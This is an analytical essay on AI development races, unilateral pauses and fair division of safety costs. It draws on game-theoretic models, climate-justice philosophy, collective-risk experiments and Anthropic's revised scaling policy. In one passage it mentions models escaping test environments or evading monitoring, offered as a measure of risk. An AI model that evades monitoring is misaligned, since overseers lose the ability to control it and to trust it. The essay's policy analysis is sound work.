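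AI developers may gain at one another's expense by moving faster, unlike the polluting countries in Hoel's model. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was an early attempt to model this. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

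In this model, suppose the leading team has a skill of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, each knows the other's skill, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The rival can reach a score of 0.5 by ignoring safety. The leader's advantage therefore lets it choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves the probability of disaster at about 70 percent.

If the leader alone publicly commits to a safety level of 0.5, its score falls to 0.3. The rival can then win with any safety level below 0.2, so it does, and the probability of disaster rises to about 80 percent. This is the harshest case of the replacement test, because too much restraint by the leader lets a less careful team win the entire race. But if the rival commits to a safety level of 0.2 instead, its score falls to 0.3, and the leader can raise its own safety level from 0.3 to almost 0.5 and still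 win. Restraint by the second-place team thus makes the leader more careful, and the probability of disaster falls to about 50 percent.

In the model, disaster also becomes more likely as the teams dislike each other more and, in many cases, as the number of teams grows. More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's skills. Each team makes only one decision, so none can see a rival slow down and respond. The result may therefore favor secrecy about skills, but it has little bearing on the effect of knowing whether a rival has kept a promise.

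### When caution spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which a credible promise of caution has a better effect. In the model, companies try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. The more companies there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

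According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the replacement test, this means *r* is negative.

A race can differ from Hoel's model, in which one country's cut makes further cuts less valuable to the others. When one company in a race slows down, its rivals can have less reason to go fast, because they don't need as much speed to keep up.

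A simple lottery illustrates this, though it is not the Chicago model itself. Suppose each company's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. If A and B both have a speed of 10, B's chance is 50 percent, and an eleventh unit of speed would raise it by 2.4 percentage points. If A cuts its speed to 2, B's chance rises to 83.3 percent, and the eleventh unit would add only 1.3 points, so B would do better to put that unit into safety work.

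But the same lottery can produce the opposite response. If A has a speed of 20 and B has a speed of 5, another unit of speed raises B's chance of winning by 3.1 percentage points. If A slows to 10, another unit raises it by 4.2 points, because A's lead is smaller. A company that slows from far ahead can therefore encourage a weaker rival to speed up. The Chicago result seems to apply best to developers that are close together. The leading American companies fit that description fairly well, but American and Chinese companies fit it less well because of the gap between them.

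Gan gives the most detailed estimate of how much one careful lab could achieve. In it, three equal labs compete for a commercial prize, and each starts by putting 50 percent of its computing power into making models more capable. If one lab almost stops this research, the other two each cut their share from 50 to 35 percent. The first lab gives up about 50 percentage points and the others give up 30 in total, so *r* is about −0.6. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it would fall to 6 percent if all three labs followed the same rule. One lab's restraint therefore brings 27 percent of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone, even when its rivals also slow down.

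How rivals respond to a small cut in one lab's research depends on the size of the prize. With three equal labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario is exactly at this boundary, so rivals don't respond to a tiny cut at all. Each lab also has to choose a constant level of research and keep to it, so it can't pause to see what the others do.

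Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for that possibility. Two companies can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays at or below what safety knowledge can handle. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's profits grow as its own technology advances, *β* the rate at which they shrink as its rival's advances, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which they summarise as a constant rate of disaster:

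- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both companies race, and permanent pacing from a level start is unstable.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the danger is 0.9 and a company with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has lost its advantage and earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed. As in the assurance game, the effect of a first step depends on what the rival expects. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so a company that publishes a useful safety method could make it easier for everyone to slow down.

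*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. A shared catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy its system, and even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. This seems to hold only if a player can't make the catastrophe less likely by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can, because its own technology determines the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the more hopeful view by arguing that when one actor races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

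### What rivals must be able to see

Rivals can't respond to restraint they don't know about or don't believe in. In the Chicago model, the key is a convincing commitment to go more slowly. Announcing a larger safety budget while keeping research speed the same gives competitors no reason to relax. They would need evidence about the speed itself, such as how much computing power the company uses to train new models, and some reason to think it can't quietly reverse its decision.

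Release dates are the easiest to check. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two companies deciding when to launch and finds that voluntary promises can sustain a delay if they are public and rivals can detect a breach. But a company can postpone a launch while it races ahead internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, a company that breaks an agreement gains a lead equal to the time before detection multiplied by 1 − *g*, where *g* is the safe pace as a fraction of top speed. If it can hide its work for six months and the safe pace is half of top speed, it gains three months of full-speed progress. At middling levels of danger, the agreement holds only if breaches are detected quickly enough. At high levels, it holds however long detection takes, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for a company that cheats undetected.

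Rivals can also learn from a first step that comes without any promise. Brandt considers countries that have similar costs of cutting pollution but don't know what those costs are. If one of them discovers that cutting is cheap, it can prove this by making a cut that would otherwise be too expensive. The others then cut more as well, because they have learned about their own costs. A developer that runs expensive-looking safety monitoring and stays competitive could have the same effect, provided that rivals can see both the monitoring and its cost. Brandt also warns that the country most likely to go first is the one most optimistic about how others will react, so it is also the most likely to have overestimated their response.

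### What it would take to know *r*

The replacement fraction for AI depends on what a developer gives up. If Anthropic turned away customers, many would probably go to OpenAI or Google within days, and *r* for sales might be close to 1. If it cancelled an order for chips, the manufacturer could sell them to a competitor, but if it kept the chips and used them for safety research, no rival would gain computing power. Rivals that already work as fast as they can might not be able to replace lost frontier research, and those that learn by copying the leader's models would slow down when the leader did. A company that wants its pause to lower the total risk should therefore consider how it pauses as well as for how long.

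Measuring *r* requires comparing what rivals did after a pause with what they would have done anyway. A researcher would need the rivals' plans from before the pause (scheduled training runs, chip orders, hiring targets and release dates) and records from afterwards, including how many staff and customers moved from the company that paused. Companies keep most of this secret, although independent evaluators who work inside several of them could collect it in confidence. The pauses of 2026 are poor evidence because they were short and OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses probably overlapped. A rival can't build a data centre in six weeks, so even a careful study of those pauses would miss any replacement that takes a year.

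The values of *a* and *b* are even harder to estimate. Evaluators could count how often each company's models escape their test environments or evade monitoring, and divide by the amount of computing power used. But these counts may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. A developer that can't measure *b* can still work out how dangerous its rivals would have to be for a pause to raise the total risk. If it expects them to pick up one-fifth of the work it gives up, the pause raises the total risk only if they are more than five times as dangerous per unit of work as it is.

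## Fair ways to divide the cost

Suppose three developers agree to fund a joint safety programme, with its own inspectors and computers, for $12 billion. Each wants the programme to exist but would prefer that the other two pay for it. Developers A, B and C have so far used computing power in the ratio 6:4:2, and their yearly revenues are $30 billion, $60 billion and $10 billion. The table shows what each would pay under three simple rules, in billions of dollars and as a percentage of its yearly revenue.

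| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 (13%) | 4 (7%) | 4 (40%) |
| Contribution, by computing power used | 6 (20%) | 4 (7%) | 2 (20%) |
| Ability to pay, by revenue | 3.6 (12%) | 7.2 (12%) | 1.2 (12%) |

A and C pay least if the bill is divided by revenue, and B pays least under either of the other rules. Revenue would therefore win a vote two to one, but B could reasonably ask why its rivals get to choose the principle. Philosophers have argued about the same principles for decades in connection with climate change.

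### Those who made the risk

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue starts from the rule parents teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. He gives two reasons for it. People who know they will have to clean up have an incentive not to make a mess. It is also unfair to take the benefits of an activity and leave others with costs they never agreed to. Telling someone else to clean up what you broke treats them as a servant. Those left with the costs may then demand that the offender carry extra burdens until the unfair advantage is gone.

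In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), the political theorist Simon Caney objects that many of the people who caused global warming are dead, and many others could not have known what their emissions would do. Shue had replied that it would be unfair to punish people for harm they couldn't foresee, but fair to hold them responsible for it. Caney doubts that this distinction helps, because he sees no clear reason why it is acceptable to make such people pay a large sum if it is wrong to punish them.

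Neither excuse works well for frontier developers. Their companies are young and mostly still exist, and they have talked about the danger for years. Amodei told a US Senate committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale", according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative.

The contribution principle has a different weakness when applied to AI. Carbon dioxide from an old factory is still warming the planet, but a training run that ended in 2023 adds little to the danger of a model trained in 2027, unless it produced knowledge or software that others still use. Computing power also measures how much work a developer did, not how dangerous the work was. If A's work was half as risky per unit of computing power as its rivals', the ratio would become 3:4:2 and A would pay $4 billion instead of $6 billion.

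Caney adds that we must decide how much each party was entitled to before we can say who took too much. If each developer was entitled to two units of computing power, the cost is divided according to how much each used beyond that, so A owes $8 billion, B owes $4 billion and C owes nothing. Depending on these choices, A owes $4 billion, $6 billion or $8 billion under the same principle.

### Those who can afford it

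Shue's second principle is that when several parties must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, the poorest of whom needs $750 to survive. If everyone pays a third of their income, the first two still have enough to live on, but the last has only $600.

The revenue rule in the table also sets a flat rate of 12 percent for each developer. Shue prefers rates that rise with wealth. In the strictest version he describes, a party with twice the assets pays at twice the rate. Under that version, A would pay $2.3 billion, B $9.4 billion and C $0.3 billion.

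The usual objection to such rates is that they discourage people from becoming more productive. Shue answers that people need some incentive to produce more, but not an unlimited one, and that more production isn't always desirable. His second point is unusually strong here because the developers want a safety programme out of worry about how fast AI is advancing. If a charge slightly weakens their incentive to grow, that is hardly a serious flaw.

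A better objection is that ability to pay ignores who caused the problem. B might have earned its $60 billion from fairly harmless products while A took most of the risks. Revenue is also a rough guide to what a company can afford. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic lost $10–15 billion from 2021 to 2025, that OpenAI was on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026, and that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. If these companies divided a bill by profit, Meta would pay nearly all of it, although its open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

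Caney combines the two principles. People who exceed a fair quota of emissions, or have done so since 1990, should pay for the excess. Rich people in any country, rather than rich countries, should cover the harm caused by earlier generations, by people with a good excuse and by those who refuse to pay. They also have a duty to build institutions that discourage such refusals.

Shue's third principle is that nobody who lacks the essentials of a decent life should have to make sacrifices for a common effort. This doesn't carry over to companies so easily, because a company that can't afford to make its product safe has no claim to stay in business comparable to a person's claim to survive. The principle does protect poor people outside the companies, who might otherwise help pay through taxes or higher prices.

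### Benefit, equal shares and current position

Under the *benefit* principle, people who gain from an activity that harms others should help remedy the harm, even if they did nothing to cause it. This could include an AI developer's early investors. It seems wrong for them to keep the whole gain while strangers bear the risk.

Caney's main objection to the principle comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Without the Industrial Revolution, different people would have met and had different children. The people alive today would not have existed, so the Industrial Revolution did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. This is a real puzzle for climate policy, but it hardly matters for AI, because someone who invested in Anthropic in 2023 would have existed anyway.

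The word "benefit" is harder to interpret because it could mean the gain from creating a risk or the gain from reducing it. If those who gain most from a safer world should pay for it, most of the cost falls on the public, including the people the developers put in danger.

*Equal shares* are easy to calculate, and nobody can reduce their bill by manipulating a measure of revenue or computing power. They also suit a programme in which each member has one vote. But an equal share is 40 percent of C's yearly revenue and 7 percent of B's, so the rule is reasonable only for developers of roughly similar size.

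Shares can also follow *current position*, so that everyone gives up the same percentage of what they have now. Climate negotiators call this *grandfathering*. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most targets as percentages of a country's own emissions in 1990. Grandfathering protects people who made long-term investments under the old rules, and powerful parties are more likely to accept an agreement that leaves them powerful. But it rewards whoever took the most before the rules existed. If developers A, B and C now train models with 6, 4 and 2 units of computing power and agree to cut their use by a quarter, A keeps 4.5 units and C keeps 1.5. A's heavy use therefore gives it the largest allowance, whereas under the contribution principle it would give A the largest share of the burden.

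### The treaty version

Governments never settled on one principle for climate policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that everyone has to help but some have to do more. The developed countries accepted special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command, a mixture of contribution to the problem and ability to pay. Governments used the same idea in that year's UN climate convention and in the Kyoto Protocol, which put binding emissions limits only on industrialised countries.

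The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) proposed also considering a country's opportunity to reduce emissions. For AI, this would mean asking which developer can reduce the most risk for the least money. It might make sense for that developer to do the work, but the others could still pay for it.

Caney regards his account as one interpretation of the treaty phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities," but he would not make people pay for their ancestors' emissions, and he would excuse those who couldn't have known that their emissions were harmful. The phrase can cover such different views because it doesn't set a weight for either ground. If the three developers gave computing power and revenue equal weight, A would pay $4.8 billion, B $5.6 billion and C $1.6 billion. B would pay more than A unless computing power got more than about 64 percent of the weight. A and B could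 both sign a document containing the phrase and then argue for years about how much weight to give computing power.

### Why weeks don't divide like dollars

Unlike money, time lost to delay can't be returned to a developer that has given up too much. The effect of a delay also depends on which developer waits, whereas a dollar buys the same safety research whoever pays it.

Suppose A is four weeks ahead of B and ten weeks ahead of C, all three work at the same speed, and they agree to waits that add up to 18 weeks. The last column shows how much later the most advanced model arrives, whoever builds it.

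| How they divide the 18 weeks | Weeks that A, B and C wait | Order afterwards | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6, 6, 6 | A first, B 4 weeks behind, C 10 behind | 6 weeks |
| By computing power | 9, 6, 3 | A first, B 1 week behind, C 4 behind | 9 weeks |
| By revenue | 5.4, 10.8, 1.8 | A first, C 6.4 weeks behind, B 9.4 behind | 5.4 weeks |
| A waits alone | 18, 0, 0 | B first, C 6 weeks behind, A 14 behind | 4 weeks |

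If every developer is delayed by the same amount of time, their ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. Equal delays therefore work more like grandfathering than the equal shares they resemble, because B and C have to stay behind A. Unequal delays change the gaps and sometimes the order. Each developer paid 12 percent of its revenue when they divided money by revenue, but dividing waiting time the same way moves B from second place to last because it had the most customers.

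Dividing the 18 weeks of delay so that A waits about 10.7 weeks, B 6.7 and C 0.7 puts all three level and delays the most advanced model the longest, by almost 11 weeks. This is the best result for anyone who wants more time, but A would have to give up its whole lead.

### Should the leader go first?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, responded to Amodei's September call for pacing by telling him to "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and don't need anyone's permission to slow down. He also thought slowing down would cost them less than they implied, because customers want predictable models and a company whose product enabled a very damaging cyberattack would face huge liability claims.

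The table partly supports him, because A's first four weeks of waiting delay the frontier whatever B and C decide. A also has more time to spare than its rivals and probably more influence over what they do next.

In *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, Caney (2014) separates the question of how to share a burden fairly from that of how to prevent harm. The case for the leader going first is mainly about preventing harm. Developer A may already have paid its fair share of the $12 billion and still be the only developer whose pause would help immediately.

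A might complain that this punishes it for success. The complaint has some merit if A's lead came from better research, although good research doesn't give a company the right to endanger other people. A has no grounds for complaint if it got ahead by spending less on safety. The more practical problem is that a developer has a reason to hide the size of its lead if it expects to pay for being ahead.

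The developers would also have to agree on who the leader is. Sacks named Anthropic and OpenAI in September, but Google said its Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. A developer could be ahead in one kind of work and behind in another, and would prefer the measure that put someone else first.

The other objection is that the leader's restraint could put the least careful company in front. In the example, if B is careless, this happens after A has waited four weeks. If B is as careful as A and only C is careless, it can't happen until A has waited ten weeks and B has waited six. The leader therefore has a good reason to take a limited first step, and the limit depends on its lead over the nearest careless rival.

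### Payers outside the race

Investors should pay part of the cost under several of these principles. They financed the risky work, they gain if it succeeds, and many of them can afford to lose money. They already bear part of the cost when a developer they own slows down. They can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does, which is a good reason to charge them before a disaster instead of after it.

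Customers could pay through higher prices. Economists recommend this for pollution because the price of a product then includes the harm done in making it. But a developer that raised prices alone would lose some customers to rivals, so the charge works much better if every frontier developer has to add it.

It is harder to say whether governments should pay. They can raise money according to people's ability to pay, and the public would benefit from the programme. But a subsidy would make taxpayers clean up the developers' mess, an arrangement Shue compares to having a servant. He also compares poor countries in climate talks to a starving man whose neighbour wants help with a leaking roof but offers him no food. Many poor countries could object in a similar way if American developers asked them to help pay for AI safety.

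The case for governments choosing the inspectors is stronger than the case for governments paying them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and Townhall argues that Congress should ask who hired "the man wearing the badge". An inspector who depends on a developer for a contract that size has a reason to be lenient. A government could choose the inspectors and charge the developers, so that those who created the risk still pay.

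### Fixed costs and small developers

Sacks objects that safety rules would also protect big companies from competition. According to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished, he wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they don't work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. Fixed costs have the same problem as equal shares, because they take a larger fraction of a smaller company's revenue. If an audit costs $20 million a year (an invented figure), it takes 0.03 percent of B's revenue and all the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million.

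The simplest reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. At those thresholds, the $20 million audit would cost a company at most 4 percent of its AI revenue or 2 percent of its research budget. When Sacks accused Anthropic of harming startups in October 2025, Jack Clark, one of its founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

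Thresholds only partly answer the objection. A company that grows past one owes the full amount at once, so a charge that rose gradually would be fairer. Townhall warns that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and keep startups out, and approval could take longer for a company that had never done it before. But Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor, and Meta can easily afford an audit, so the concern about Meta is really about what the rules would forbid.

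Exempting small developers also leaves some risk, because someone can download a small model and remove its safeguards. The computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall, so Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year.

Townhall prefers product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so costs a harmless startup little. This applies the contribution principle after harm has occurred. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay left out liability, but in November he wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every safety rule. He also wants regulation. Liability alone can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe if the damage would far exceed what the company owns.

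### How people divide a burden in the laboratory

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had 30 groups of six students play a game about a shared danger. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, its members kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

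A student who paid an equal share of the target kept €20. If nobody had paid, each student would have kept an average of €4 when the probability of loss was 90 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €36 when it was 10 percent. Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent and none when it was 10 percent.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues repeated the game with 40 groups of six, the same €120 target and a 50 percent probability of loss. This time a computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the rest, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. Players in some groups could also make two non-binding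 announcements of how much they planned to pay.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success less likely, and pledges seem to have helped, especially in the unequal groups. With only ten groups in each condition, these differences could be partly due to chance. At a 50 percent risk, five of ten groups succeeded after three compulsory equal payments, but only one of Milinski's ten groups succeeded without them. That difference could also be partly due to chance, but the compulsory start may have given the players some confidence in one another.

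The successful groups with an unequal start divided the burden in much the same way. The rich paid more in the later rounds, until everyone had paid about €20 over the whole game. Rich players in these groups also began early, paying an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have paid more in the free rounds. The three developers would probably disagree in a similar way about computing power and revenue.

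The students had an easier problem than AI developers because they knew exactly how much they needed to collect and no player could profit from overtaking another. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that people still cooperate when they are unsure how bad a disaster would be, but that cooperation collapses when they don't know where the dangerous threshold lies. Nobody knows which level of AI capability would be disastrous. A fixed budget such as $12 billion would give developers a definite target, but unlike in the game, reaching it wouldn't guarantee their safety.

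In the unequal groups that failed, rich players paid an average of €12.83 over the game and poor players paid €18.17. Tavoni and colleagues concluded that the poor were unwilling to make up for what the rich had not paid.

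## What is owed when others do not do their share

In the unequal groups that failed in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, the six players fell €27 short of their target on average. If the three poor players had each paid another €9, the group would have succeeded and each poor player would have kept €12.83. Without that payment, each had €21.83 and a 50 percent chance of losing it all, an expected value of €10.92. Covering the shortfall would have left the poor players slightly better off on average, but they would have paid more than twice as much as the rich players.

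Philosophers call this *taking up the slack*, which means doing more than one's fair share because others do less than theirs. A person's *fair share* is the part of the total cost they would bear if everyone complied with a just division. The poor players might have accepted the bad bargain out of self-interest, but it is less clear whether anyone has a duty to accept such a bargain.

### Two rescuers and two children

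Two children are drowning in a pond. Two strangers, Ada and Ben, could each easily save one, but Ben walks away. Ada saves one child and could just manage to save the other. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) builds on a case like this to ask what each rescuer owes, and to whom.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone did their part, and he applies this even to rescuing drowning children. He sees helping people as a joint project, so one member's failure shouldn't increase the demands on the rest. David Miller agrees that justice requires only a fair share, but he thinks someone who has done their share has a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do more. L. J. Cohen thought that extra help might be good but that nobody had to give it, according to the notes for Pomona College's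 *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019). He also worried that people would be more tempted to leave the work to the conscientious if they knew the conscientious had to make up for everyone else.

Anja Karnein answers in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that Ada's complaint is against Ben, so it doesn't reduce what she owes the child. It may affect what Ben owes Ada afterwards, such as compensation. Zofia Stemplowska (2016) also defends a duty to take up the slack. This view fits the case better than Murphy's, because the child didn't treat Ada unfairly and would die as a result of Ben's unfairness.

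Finley says Ben wrongs both the child he didn't save and Ada, whom he left to do his share. This also answers part of Cohen's worry. Ada can predict that Ben will do nothing and still hold him to his duty to help, and her extra work doesn't cancel that duty. But Finley admits that people may still be tempted.

Ada's duty has limits too. Suppose there are three children, and Ben, the stronger swimmer, could save two as easily as Ada could save one. He saves none, and she saves two with tremendous effort. Finley holds that only Ben has wronged the child who drowns, because Ada couldn't have done more. Finley reports a further limit from the philosopher Joe Horton, who thinks the objection to doing other people's work gets stronger as the amount of that work increases.

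With more rescuers, those who do nothing can use each other as an excuse. In another of Finley's cases, six children are drowning and three people can each save up to three of them. One saves three and the other two save none. Each of those two can say that helping would not have left the first rescuer with fewer children to save, because the other would still have done nothing and the two who helped would have had to save three each. Two AI developers could make the same excuse to a third that slows down.

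Finley rejects this excuse with the example of a poisoned man who needs two ingredients, each held by a different person. If one refuses to hand hers over and the other hurries to help, only the one who refused is to blame for his death. If neither offers, both are to blame, although neither could have saved him without the other. By the same reasoning, a developer that can't make a slowdown work alone should at least be willing to join one.

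### When walking away pays

Now suppose that Ada and Ben are couriers racing for a contract worth €50,000. If both stop at the pond, each loses a few minutes and they set off again with equal chances. If only Ada stops, Ben wins. She gives up a 50% chance of winning €50,000, worth €25,000 on average, and his expected winnings rise by the same amount.

If a fair share means one child, Ada still has to save one. But if it means the sacrifice she would make if everyone complied, her share is a few minutes and some wet clothes, and saving even one child now requires a far greater sacrifice. If her duty is limited to her share, she could conclude that she may run past the pond. On this view, a person may do less than her usual part when other people's failures have made it unfairly demanding.

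That conclusion is hard to accept, because the child is in the same danger as before and had no part in Ben's decision. Most people who believe in a duty to rescue don't think it requires ruinous sacrifices, so Ada might have an excuse if stopping meant losing her home, whoever caused that loss. Losing a chance of a contract is a much weaker excuse for leaving a child to drown.

A developer that slows down alone is in a similar position. It bears the relative cost as well as the absolute one, and some of the customers it loses go to its rivals. On Karnein's reasoning, the rivals may owe it compensation, but their unfairness doesn't weaken the public's claim to protection. A large enough cost might weaken that claim, although a company's bankruptcy is less serious than a person's ruin.

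Joseph Heath argues in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) that a company may treat competitors in ways that would be wrong among colleagues, because the checks built into a market make rivalry benefit the public. In his wider theory, this permission doesn't cover profiting from a market failure, such as pollution that harms outsiders. The risk of an AI catastrophe also falls on outsiders. On Heath's argument, then, a developer may take its rival's customers with a better product, but has much less justification for winning them by skipping precautions that protect everyone.

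In *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* (1991), Ronald Green proposed five conditions for using other people's conduct to justify one's own. The excuse clearly needs conditions. A shop that opens on Sundays because its rivals do harms hardly anyone, but a factory that dumps waste in a river for the same reason makes the water worse for everyone downstream.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

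The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to another chemist who would pursue the work more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooked that George is responsible for what he does himself in a way he is not for what someone else does after he refuses.

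George's reason for accepting is what economists call the *replacement excuse*. Whether it holds as a claim about results depends on how much of the work others would take over and how dangerously they would do it. But even if the result would be the same, someone still has to do the harmful thing, and it is not obvious why having a substitute available should free that person of responsibility.

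Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments to test whether people justify selfish choices with the excuse that someone else would make them anyway. A 2017 version of the paper reported that people did not use this excuse when a social norm classed the selfish action as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no such norm existed and someone else could step in. The 2023 version is more cautious, and concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits use of the excuse.

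In another experiment, people in groups of eight could each take €10 or refuse it. If even one member took the money, eight mice died. People in these groups were more likely to take the money than people who each decided alone about a single mouse.

The excuse was weaker than it probably felt, because a small chance of making the difference can matter a lot when more is at stake. If each of the other seven has a 30 percent chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is about 8 percent, and a refusal saves 0.66 mice on average, compared with one mouse for a person deciding alone. If each has only a 20 percent chance, a refusal saves 1.7 mice on average.

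Danzer and Holzmann found that such excuses made selfish consumption easier for consumers to justify morally, and also affected how common and socially acceptable they thought selfish behaviour was. If executives respond similarly, a company that publicly says its rivals would carry on regardless may make carrying on seem more normal. However, these experiments tested individuals, and company boards may respond differently because they have lawyers, shareholders and months to decide.

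A market can produce the same result without changing anyone's morals. If nine sellers refuse an order on principle and a tenth accepts it, the customer gets what he wanted from the least scrupulous seller.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards they would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a line stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced this with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains no general promise to pause alone. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

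1. If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would continue.
2. Those rivals take weaker precautions.
3. Staying at the frontier gives Anthropic influence and knowledge it can use to make AI safer, and a pause would cost it both.
4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe, so Anthropic should not commit itself to one.

Anthropic said that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

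Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity instead of a warning. The record since February is mixed. OpenAI paused some training twice, but did so because of its own accidents. Several leading companies, including Anthropic, also signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI did not match Anthropic's November delay, but its leaders proposed limits that day on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz reported.

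Rivals will probably continue during a short pause, though perhaps not at the same speed. Nobody knows what they would do during a long one. The premise that rivals will continue is also somewhat circular. OpenAI could defend its refusal to pause by predicting that Anthropic would continue, and Anthropic made that prediction more credible when it dropped its promise.

Anthropic has not shown that its rivals are less careful in general. Under the new policy, if it decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high and proceeds partly because rivals pose risks anyway, it must publish what it knows about how their capabilities and safeguards compare with its own. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. That is better than an unexplained claim, but Anthropic would still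 be judging its competitors when rating them poorly lets it keep working.

Karnofsky's own defence makes it harder to accept the premise that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. He argues against stricter commitments tied to competitors because it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good their safeguards are. If so, it is also hard for Anthropic to know that those safeguards are worse than its own. A company's caution can also change. If a careful developer keeps up with a reckless one by copying its speed and precautions, it is no longer the more careful of the two.

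**Does staying at the frontier make AI safer?** Anthropic (2026) says its old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by March 2026. This is real influence, but part of it came from publishing a policy that included a promise to pause, so it is poor evidence that keeping the promise would have reduced Anthropic's influence.

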